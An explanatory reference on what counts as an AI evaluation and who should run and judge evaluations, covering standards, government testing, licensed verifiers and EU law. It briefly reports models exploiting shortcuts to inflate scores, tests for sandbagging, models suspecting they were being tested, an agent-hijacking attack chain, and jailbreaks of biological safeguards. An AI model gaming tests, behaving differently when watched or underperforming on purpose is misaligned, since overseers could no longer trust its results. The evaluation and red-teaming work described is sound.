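ISO/IEC's 2012 standard for organisations that certify products, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services*, defines evaluation as the "combination of the selection and determination functions", which means choosing what to examine and establishing the facts about it. Review and the decision to certify come afterwards. ISO/IEC also lists audit among the terms for selection and determination, which makes an audit one way of carrying out an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues instead treat evaluation as part of an audit. The experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed also disagreed about which is part of the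 other.

The ISO/IEC standards for AI offer good names for activities close to evaluation, but no single meaning of "evaluation" that AI researchers could simply adopt. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) defines testing as activities that help with the "discovery or evaluation of properties", but "evaluation" is not among the 46 terms it defines. A draft of the next part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), lists evaluation, simulation and formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) as ways to verify and validate a system. Guidance from ISO/IEC (2024) uses the word to mean judging an AI system's quality on characteristics such as correctness and capacity.

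### Seven hard cases

The table applies each definition's wording to seven kinds of work. The last column gives the closest ISO/IEC term. These matches are interpretations, because ISO and IEC have not classified these cases.

| Case | Network | Burden and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Closest ISO/IEC term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Testing |
| Expert red-team exercise | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Testing |
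| Human uplift study | No | Yes | Probably | Testing |
| Interpretability probe | Unclear | No | Yes | Testing |
| Monitoring of live use | No | Yes | Yes | Surveillance |
| Review of a developer's risk report | No | Probably not | Yes | Review |
| Incident investigation | Only replayed tasks | Only the AI's behaviour | Yes | Inspection |

Only the benchmark run counts as an evaluation under all three definitions. They still differ slightly, because the Network defines the evaluation as the set of tasks and not the work of running and scoring them, so its definition, read literally, doesn't require anyone to score the answers.

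Red-team experts choose each move in response to the last one, so there may be no identifiable set of tasks. They also often test a whole system with its safeguards on, while the Network's definition mentions only a model. Yet the Network lists red-team testing among the "evaluations" that its guide leaves out, so it uses the word more broadly than it defines it. Burden and colleagues also treat red-teaming as a common method of evaluation. If a rule requiring evaluators to contain their tests copied the Network's definition, a company could argue that the rule didn't cover improvised attacks, which are especially hard to plan for.

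The Network's wording excludes uplift studies because the tasks are given to people, although its guide calls them evaluations too. Burden and colleagues include studies of whether a language model makes workers more productive. Brundage and colleagues don't mention users, so their definition includes an uplift study only if the help a model gives is a property of the model. That reading fits a trial of whether AI helps beginners grow cells, but it is hard to apply to the study of Chinese pupils whose exam scores were lower if they used AI, since an exam score is a fact about a pupil. Brundage and colleagues' definition therefore covers the most about companies but less about effects on society than Burden and colleagues' does.

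An interpretability probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to detect whether the model registers that it is being tested. The researchers usually give the model some input, which might count as a task, but their evidence comes from inside the model rather than from its answers. Burden and colleagues exclude interpretability to concentrate on work that measures behaviour directly, though they accept that understanding a model's inner workings may help to predict what it does. This limit is sensible for a literature survey but would work badly in a reporting rule. Anthropic used tools that read internal states to study whether awareness of being tested had affected the choices of Mythos 5.2. A rule with this limit would require the company to report the behavioural test but let it leave out evidence about whether the test's results can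 be trusted.

During live use, customers choose the tasks and the evaluator only watches, so monitoring does not meet the Network's definition. Burden and colleagues accept evidence from real operation, such as driving an autonomous car on public roads, and Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring to continue between audits. But "monitoring" is also ambiguous. In ISO/IEC's standard on AI testing, it means periodically repeating the original model tests after release, so a developer could monitor in this sense by rerunning a benchmark every month, without looking at how customers use its product. The closest general term, surveillance, means repeating checks so that an earlier statement of conformity stays valid, but most AI products have no such statement.

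Reviewing a developer's risk report may produce no new measurements, in which case the Network would not count it as evaluation, and Burden and colleagues probably would not either. Brundage and colleagues call it analysis, or verification if the reviewer only checks particular claims. ISO/IEC places review after evaluation, because a reviewer considers whether the evaluation was good enough. When METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support a conclusion about automated research, it was therefore doing a review in ISO/IEC's terms, but an evaluation in those of Brundage and colleagues. ISO/IEC's term is clearer, because "review" does not suggest that METR ran the tests.

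An incident investigation has to establish what the model did and how the company let it happen. Burden and colleagues cover the model's behaviour but not the company's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues cover both and recommend that a serious incident trigger a new review. Under the Network's definition, Anthropic was evaluating Claude Opus 4.7 when it replayed the moment when the model found a real company, but not when it searched old transcripts, even though that search uncovered the first three incidents. ISO/IEC's term "inspection" fits if the investigators compare what happened with stated requirements.

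### What a duty to evaluate would demand

A broad definition of evaluation gives developers more ways to comply with a duty to evaluate, without obliging them to do more. Suppose a law required only that developers evaluate each model before release. A score on one multiple-choice benchmark would satisfy the Network's definition. It would also satisfy Brundage and colleagues' definition, which includes any activity that measures a property of a model. Burden and colleagues also require the result to inform a decision, but a company could meet that condition by mentioning the score at its release meeting.

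The ISO/IEC definition treats evaluation as a step towards showing that an object meets specified requirements, so a legal duty to evaluate would have no clear content until somebody wrote those requirements. That may be an advantage, because the gap would be obvious before the law took effect.

A broad definition has the opposite effect when "evaluation" appears in a rule that grants access or requires publication, because outsiders would learn more. If a law gave outsiders access to a company "for the purpose of evaluation", the right would, under the Network's wording, cover people with test questions but not people investigating an accident. If a company had to publish all its evaluations, it could use the same wording to withhold an uplift trial.

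So no definition, however broad or narrow, is strict in every context. A definition can set out what kind of work counts as an evaluation, but the duty to evaluate has to specify which systems the developer must examine, for which properties, how thoroughly and by when.

### A shared wording

The following wording is this reference's own construction, and no government institute or standards body has adopted it.

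> An AI evaluation is work that gathers or analyses evidence to reach a conclusion about a property of an AI model, an AI system, its effects in use, or an organisation responsible for it. Work that only checks whether a specific claim is true is verification. Anyone who reports an evaluation must declare the object examined, the property, the purpose, the evaluator's relation to the developer, the evaluator's access, and the limits of the conclusion.

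All seven cases count under this wording, provided the reviewer of a risk report does more than check individual claims. A set of tasks on its own is a test or a benchmark, and becomes part of an evaluation when someone uses it to reach a conclusion. A sales demonstration does not count, and neither do scores that a developer uses only to train a model.

Covering products and organisations together has some precedent. The draft ISO/IEC framework *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), hosted online by the Indian standards bureau (BIS), would let a scheme combine results about an AI system with results about the management practices of the organisation using it.

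The declaration is a reporting rule, not part of the definition. An evaluator who hid the purpose of a test would break the rule, but the test would still be an evaluation. As the previous section argued about containment, carelessness should not exempt work from the rules.

Filling in the six facts need not take long. For the Zero Energy exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could have written:

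| Fact | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Object | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, working through tools on a prepared machine |
| Property | Ability to break into a simulated company network, starting without a login |
| Purpose | To learn whether models can attack a better-defended network than in earlier tests |
| Relation to the developer | A government institute that relied on OpenAI for access |
| Access | Use of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled |
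| Limits | Nobody was defending the network, a misconfigured router made it easier to attack, and the results do not describe the public products |

AISI already published most of this. The declaration would put it in one place and make it harder for a less careful evaluator to leave such information out.

Facts describe an evaluator's relation to the developer better than a label does. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an outside consultant who works for a company and under its control still performs a first-party assessment. Its examples of second parties include regulators that enforce consumer protection law, because they represent users' interests. ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the result). When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each was independent in this sense but had a commercial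 interest in how its rival looked. A useful declaration would therefore state who paid, who chose the scope and who could block publication. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

The limits should include how long the conclusion is likely to hold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and users change how they behave. An evaluator can say which changes would make the result out of date, even without knowing when they will come.

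### Can one definition serve both science and law?

Researchers need freedom to explore and often refine what they are measuring as they learn more, so a definition of "evaluation" that suits them may be too vague to enforce. A company facing a fine needs to know in advance exactly what it must do, but a definition precise enough for a court may tie evaluators to the methods in use when it was written. Burden and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already uses "evaluation" both for measuring a model's capabilities and for work meant to identify its risks.

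The shared wording avoids part of this problem because it leaves methods and thresholds to others. ISO and IEC similarly put terms common to many standards in a general vocabulary, and individual standards add the definitions that only they need. A law could likewise take the core definition and add that developers of a certain size must test whether the deployed system helps with biological weapons. Researchers could use the same core definition without taking on the legal requirement.

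But the boundaries of the core are unclear. An engineer who glances at a chart of customer complaints has arguably analysed evidence and reached a conclusion. It doesn't matter much whether a researcher calls this an evaluation, but it would matter a great deal if a penalty depended on it. Legislators should therefore specify the required activity wherever they attach a penalty, and use "evaluation" only as a heading for a group of such activities. The objection is right about penalties, but it is a weaker argument against sharing a word in reports, contracts and guidance, where most of the confusion described so far has arisen.

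### Would weak work pass as evaluation?

Under the shared wording, a company could have an outsider run an old benchmark on which every leading model scores about the same, and then advertise its product as "independently evaluated". A stricter definition might require a valid test, a competent evaluator or a minimum level of access.

If the definition included quality, people would have to agree on how good a piece of work was before they could tell whether the rules applied to it. Experts often disagree about validity, and a developer whose test turned out badly would have a reason to argue that it had never been an evaluation. It is simpler to count a bad evaluation as an evaluation and make its weaknesses visible. In this example, the declaration would have to give the property as something like "answers to school-level science questions" and state that the score provides no evidence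 about misuse.

That helps only people who read the declaration. A company can put it in an appendix or describe the limits vaguely, and an honest description doesn't improve a poor test. One partial remedy is to require companies to name the object and the property whenever they use the word in public, so that "evaluated" becomes "model evaluated for school-level science". Another is to keep stronger words, such as "certification" and "audit", for stronger claims. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, certification is a third party's statement, made after a review and a decision, that an object has met specified requirements. Under the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*, an AI auditor assesses whether organisations conform to standards, policies or legal requirements. "Evaluation" doesn't imply that requirements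 were met or even checked, because an evaluation can end with a bad result or have no requirement to compare the result with.

These remedies reduce the harm from weak work but do not remove it. Somebody still has to set specific minimum requirements, such as how much elicitation an evaluator must do before reporting that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

### What government institutes agree on

The Network's members discussed evaluation practice in San Diego in 2025, at a meeting alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which they agreed, and describes the list as not exhaustive:

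- Evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether to estimate a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and set up the test to match.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
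- They should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they used.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should include estimates of uncertainty, and test conditions should resemble real use.
- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

This directly supports declaring an evaluation's purpose, and gives good support to declaring its limits. For instance, an evaluator who tested a chatbot's safeguards only in English should list that as a limit. The property is also uncontroversial, since the Network's later guide tells evaluators to define what they are measuring. But the eight points do not mention the evaluator's relation to the developer or the access the evaluator had. Those two declarations go beyond what the institutes have reported agreeing on, and developers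 may resist them more than the others.

Five questions remained open, including whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. Some outside evaluators use risk models, but a run on a public benchmark may have nothing to do with risk. The shared wording requires a purpose and leaves the risk model optional, so it works whichever way the institutes decide. Members had also not settled what evaluators should prioritise when money, staff and time are short, and a definition can't help much with that.

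They were undecided about how flexible report templates should be. Six required facts would make a very short template, and evaluators could add whatever their method needed. Secrecy is a harder problem for the declaration, because a full account of a dangerous test could help someone reproduce the capability. An evaluator could still declare that some details are missing and explain why, as METR did for the redactions in its report on Anthropic.

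The last open question was how to test AI systems rather than models. Members agreed that evaluators should examine systems but had not agreed on the best way to do it. Yet the Network's definition, published the following July, mentions only a model. Its guide could correct this while keeping almost all of its advice. It would call a set of tasks a "benchmark", as others do, and use "evaluation" for the work of reaching a conclusion about a model or a system.

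## Who should design, run, judge and act on evaluations

People who agree on what an evaluation is can still disagree about whose job it is. In mid-2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had released to the public, days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. That would have required an agreed level of acceptable risk and a judge whom both sides accepted.

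Most proposals for dividing the work start from one of three positions. Developers could lead and invite outsiders where useful, governments could test models or commission the tests, or private verifiers could compete to do the testing under a public licence.

### Developers lead and invite outsiders

The main reason to leave developers in charge is that they know their models best. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, holds that outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's internal safety work. It adds that few outside organisations can do these assessments rigorously and securely, and that their methods differ so much that the results are hard to compare. On this view, the developer decides when and how deeply to involve outsiders.

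The Frontier Model Forum lists three possible functions for outside assessors. One is confirmation, which means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun selected tests, which is most useful when a result is surprising or close to a limit, for example if a model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research. An assessor can also review the method, for instance by asking whether a capture-the-flag exercise requires real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. A "holistic review" follows the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit this description. The Forum concedes that an assessor who only reads documents may not learn how safeguards perform under stress, because documents describe how safeguards should work.

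Outside assessors can make findings more robust by using their own methods, such as Apollo Research's tests for scheming or a red team's attacks on a model's safeguards. A conclusion is more credible if people reach it by different methods. Outsiders can also supplement the developer's team with skills or staff that it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company's internal use without checking any of the company's claims.

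A company that says it "worked with third parties" could mean any of these, though they differ a lot in independence. For example, a specialist who works under the developer's control is still a first party in ISO/IEC's terms. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near one might also need robustness work. But the developer usually makes the first estimate of how near its model is to the threshold, so a company that thinks its model is further away than it is may also commission too little outside scrutiny.

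OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives outside evaluators more detailed advice. It recommends that they state which claim a test supports, because the claim determines the right "harness", the software through which a model uses tools, keeps track of a long task and retries failed steps.

- To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and a budget that a capable user might have.
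- To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use a shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance.
- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker they have in mind.

The choice of harness can determine the result. When the UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied one successful jailbreak repeatedly across a long task. Trying individual prompts by hand could have made the safeguards look stronger. OpenAI also warns that an evaluator who gives the attacker an unrealistic budget will overstate the danger.

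OpenAI wants evaluators to check for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and to report how these affected the score. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers stopped counting successes that exploited a shortcut. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform if high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

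OpenAI gives evaluators advice on elicitation and, where they need it, access to models' written reasoning. It also asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, because results from a simpler interface could understate what users can get from the model. This is sound advice for anyone who runs such tests, but it doesn't cover who should decide whether a result is acceptable. It also doesn't cover tests of misalignment or propensity, which OpenAI leaves to future work.

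Critics of this arrangement see a conflict of interest, because a developer gains from a launch but also chooses the assessor, the scope and the response to a bad result. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded an institute that campaigns for outside audits, says that companies "kind of write their own rules", according to The Decoder. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. Some developers share the concern. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, quotes Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 as saying that "self-assessment is not enough".

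The developers reply that good outside assessors exercise independent judgement and that detailed reports let readers spot a weak test. This answers the objection only for tests that the developer commissions and agrees to publish. The developer can still decline to commission a test, or release the model despite a bad result.

### Governments test or commission the tests

If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the model's developer. Governments answer to those people, at least in democracies, and also hold classified knowledge that a test may need. Other industries offer some precedent. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a 2025 Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, cites nine case studies of auditing in which public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the work where risks were high and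 information was sensitive.

Government testing of AI is well under way, though developers take part voluntarily. By May 2026 all five major US developers had agreed to give the US institute, CAISI, access to their models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that developers supply model versions with reduced safeguards and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

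OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the two institutes found in its products. In July 2025, CAISI began testing ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the full sequence worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

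AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until after the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. By the end, it considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Attacks that got past the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while AISI was developing them. Real attackers would also have found it harder to develop these attacks, because AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers.

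OpenAI had an interest in presenting this work as a success, but NIST also credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements. The episode is good evidence that government teams can find serious problems that a developer has missed, and that testing alongside development need not be slow. It doesn't show what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the work depended on in-depth access that companies provided.

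This dependence is the best argument for mandatory review, because developers have less reason to volunteer the more they have to hide. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the car industry, where US government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national safety standards. The Trump administration was reportedly considering mandatory review of AI models in May 2026. Its executive order of 2 June instead prohibits mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm K&L Gates.

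The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* created a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the work. Moving evaluation into government therefore does not by itself ensure that different people set the standard and apply it.

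Governments may also lack the staff, money and speed to keep up. The US institute, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. By November the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Supporters of government testing can point to the UK, which has far fewer leading AI companies than the United States but funds a much larger institute. A small budget is a political choice, and a government short of expertise can hire it, as AISI did when SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy. More money would do less to protect an institute from political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear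 that officials there could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think the closer relationship could bring the institute more prominence and funding. Publishing methods and results would help outsiders judge which view is right, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the voluntary testing framework the White House completed in August was still secret on 10 September.

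### Verifiers compete under a public licence

Fathom proposes keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. A government would decide which safety outcomes it wants. Government-licensed private organisations, which Fathom calls independent verification organisations, would then compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Fathom wants these verifiers to test the models with their own tools and methods rather than just confirm that a company followed its stated procedures.

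Developers would have to take part where the possible harm is catastrophic, such as loss of control or an attack with biological weapons. For other harms to people and property, they could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain a trusted label, clearer legal standing and easier access to insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers.

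Hadfield, who helped to develop the idea, considers the alternative of giving CAISI more money to run the tests, but objects that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Red teams can learn a lot about a model, but nobody can say how much testing is enough to call it safe. The best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. She expects a licensed market to attract investment and skilled people to the science of measurement.

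This is a good argument for paying more people to invent tests, but a weaker one for licensing them to pass or fail models now. If nobody knows how much testing is enough, a private verifier's certificate could convey more certainty than the science supports.

The main criticism is that verifiers might compete by being lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that in most current schemes the developer would choose and pay its verifier. A verifier that often fails models could then lose clients to one that rarely does. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer who underestimates a risk loses its own money.

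Fathom expects competition to have the opposite effect. In *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, its report on a workshop it held in February 2026, Fathom predicts a "race to the top" in which verifiers compete to offer better evaluations. It also admits that the market is still small, partly because too few companies want to buy independent assurance.

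Whether competition makes verifiers stricter or more lenient probably depends on why the developer wants verification. A company that volunteers for it to impress hospitals or insurers has a reason to choose a strict verifier, because a certificate that every company gets won't impress them. But a company that needs a pass before it may launch has a reason to choose the most lenient licensed verifier. Fathom partly accepts this, and says that a competitive market fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the compulsory one. Catastrophic risks belong to the compulsory tier, so competition is least likely to raise standards where a lenient verdict would do the most damage. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers itself or by repeating a sample of their tests.

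### Sorting tests by what they require

None of these arrangements has to cover every test. Thurnherr and colleagues propose choosing the designer of each evaluation separately. Design here includes working out how harm could occur, turning that into a question, writing the tasks and deciding how to elicit and score answers. They describe four approaches:

- A government institute designs the evaluation in-house, which protects secrets and independence but costs a lot and does nothing to help outside evaluators grow.
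- The institute works with contractors, who add specialist skills but take effort to coordinate.
- Governments or AI companies fund third parties to work on their own. This leaves room for experiments and for several groups to repeat each other's work, but gives the public body less control over quality.
- AI companies design it themselves, with plenty of expertise and at low cost, but with a conflict of interest.

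To choose between them, a government first asks who could do the work, then which of those candidates should. The second answer depends on who would be quickest, who is independent enough given the danger, and whether a public body would notice a bad evaluation. The memo's summary mentions nine criteria for these decisions, but its text numbers only eight. The table applies those eight to one of the memo's examples, a test that needs classified knowledge of weapons, and to an example added here, a test of ordinary reliability.

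| Criterion | Can a model give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon? | Does an airline's AI agent handle refunds correctly every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Rare weapons expertise | The airline's rules and its customers' usual requests |
| Secrecy | May need classified data | Ordinary business confidentiality |
| Urgency | High if no good test exists | Usually low, since staff can approve refunds meanwhile |
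| Incentive to prevent harm | Weak, because outsiders bear most of the harm | Fairly strong, because the airline loses money and customers |
| Access to the model | Extensive | The access that any business customer has |
| Cost | High | Low, mostly repeated runs |
| Skill in the method | Advanced elicitation | Routine test-writing and scoring |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard, since few people may see it | Easy, since others can rerun it |

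For the bioweapons test, Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should do the work in-house. Some private staff hold security clearances, but large projects with classified material are difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material. The developer, the airline or an outside firm could design the refund test, so the choice can depend on cost and convenience, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. If the same agent gave medical advice, mistakes would be more serious and the evaluator's independence would matter more.

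Organizations outside government can design some tests that concern weapons. For studies of whether a model helps people make biological weapons with public information, Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several third parties, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of cyber misuse that need no special access to the model.

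Thurnherr and colleagues don't assign weights to the criteria, which matters most in an emergency. They say that when harm may be near and no adequate test exists, whoever can design one fastest should do so. That will often be the developer, whose conflict of interest is most worrying when the danger is high. A government could accept the developer's test as a stopgap while commissioning an independent one.

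### Different layers suit different actors

The memo covers only tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Google DeepMind researchers who divided evaluation into three layers also consider wider effects. They make developers mainly responsible for evaluating capability, application makers for human interaction, and governments and other outside groups for systemic impact. They base this division on what each party knows. Developers know and control what they are building. Application makers adapt the model for a particular use and may hold data on how customers use it. Effects on society can take years to appear, and studying them may require public data or knowledge of a field such as health.

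In the refund example, the developer would test whether its model can follow a long set of rules. The airline would find out whether real passengers get the money they are owed, including those who explain their problem badly. A consumer regulator could track whether refunds fall across the industry as more airlines adopt such agents.

The researchers describe these as primary responsibilities and see good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities too. Outside checks are especially useful when one company fills two of the roles. OpenAI, for instance, develops its models and runs ChatGPT, so it would be mainly responsible for two of the three layers.

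### Who sets the limit and who can stop a release

Under the company frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer sets the thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers are well qualified to measure the risk because they know how their models work, but that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how much danger other people should bear. This is a strong reason for a public body to set the limit, even if private organisations do all the testing.

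Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about the government's role. According to Fathom's comparison of proposals from June 2026, Anthropic would have CAISI set safety outcomes and let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. OpenAI would have CAISI set only the method for audits, let developers hire their own auditors, and give the government an advisory role. A draft bill in Congress took a middle position on release by letting attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment.

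A public limit is useful only if a test can show whether a model exceeds it, and no such test exists for some of the most serious risks. In those cases, officials, verifiers and developers will have to rely partly on judgement, so they need to decide before a launch whose judgement prevails. The table compares the three positions at each step. The government column assumes mandatory review, which the United States does not have.

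| Step | Developers lead | Government review | Licensed verifiers | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to examine | Developer, sometimes with outside experts | Government | Government sets the outcomes and the verifier works out what to test | No |
| Design the tests | Developer, plus outsiders with their own methods | Government institute, with contractors if needed | Verifier | Partly, since all make room for outside specialists |
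| Run the tests | Developer, plus outsiders it invites | Developer, then government institute | Developer, then verifier | Mostly, though only the developer-led view makes outside testing optional |
| Judge what the results show | Developer, with outside confirmation if it wants it | Government | Verifier | No |
| Set the acceptable level of risk | Developer | Government | Government | No, because the developer-led view leaves this to the company |
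| Decide on release | Developer | Government | Developer, unless a court or the government blocks it | No |
| Fix the problems found | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yes |

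## What laws and agreements require of each party

The rules in force in late 2026 mostly combine evaluation by developers with testing by governments. EU law requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models and lets the European Commission test those models itself. In the United States, federal testing is voluntary for developers, but some states require them to publish how they assess risk.

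### The EU's AI Act (law)

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". Such a model matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models, and harm from it could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. The central duty, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art.

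The EU AI Act does not define "model evaluation". Article 55 requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art, so an old benchmark that every leading model passes would hardly be enough. But the article's wording leaves open whether a developer has to study the people who use a model, or how its own staff use it.

Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of developing their models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains. A breach can cost a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

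### The Code of Practice (voluntary)

Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

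The Code's glossary defines model evaluation as "a systemic risk assessment technique", which is close to circular, but its examples are more informative. They include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, human uplift studies and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. This is much broader than giving a model a set of tasks. But the Code treats expert interviews and reviews of past incidents as separate sources of information, and monitoring after release as a separate duty, so these are part of assessing risk but not of evaluation.

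Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. Before release they carry out a full assessment. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and start again. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
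- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Under the Code, which helps developers comply with the law, the developer makes the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. For each of these risks, it defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to make that decision. It must leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can challenge the developer's decision.

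The Code sets stricter requirements for the quality of tests. Evaluators must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as relevant attackers could, and must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. Results must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. A developer can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. This documentation is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a record of correct predictions.

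Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report with the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model cheats in 5% of runs, five random samples will miss the cheating about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, though it may not know when it needs them.

### When the Code calls for outside evaluators

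Signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment, in addition to the company's own tests. This applies to each systemic risk separately, and there are only two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
2. The developer has failed to appoint qualified evaluators despite starting its search early and promptly notifying the candidates it found.

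The first exception has three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The two models must also have no known differences, for instance in their safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to materially increase the risk.

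A company that launches a smaller, cheaper version of a model it assessed last year probably does not need outside evaluators if the new version scores lower on every relevant benchmark and has the same safeguards. If it launches a new flagship that is much better at hacking than its predecessor, it needs outside evaluators to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but may not need them to assess the risk of manipulation.

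A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also be used if the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer can therefore use a model for comparison that no outsider has ever evaluated.

For the second exception, the Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it may still release the model. Neither urgency nor cost is an exception. The Code does not address a search that fails because evaluators rejected the developer's terms, which could matter in a field with so few qualified organisations.

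After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. Only the first exception applies to this duty. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow their published rules for disclosing weaknesses and do not cause specified harms, such as deliberate disruption of the service. They may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

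### Who counts as qualified and independent

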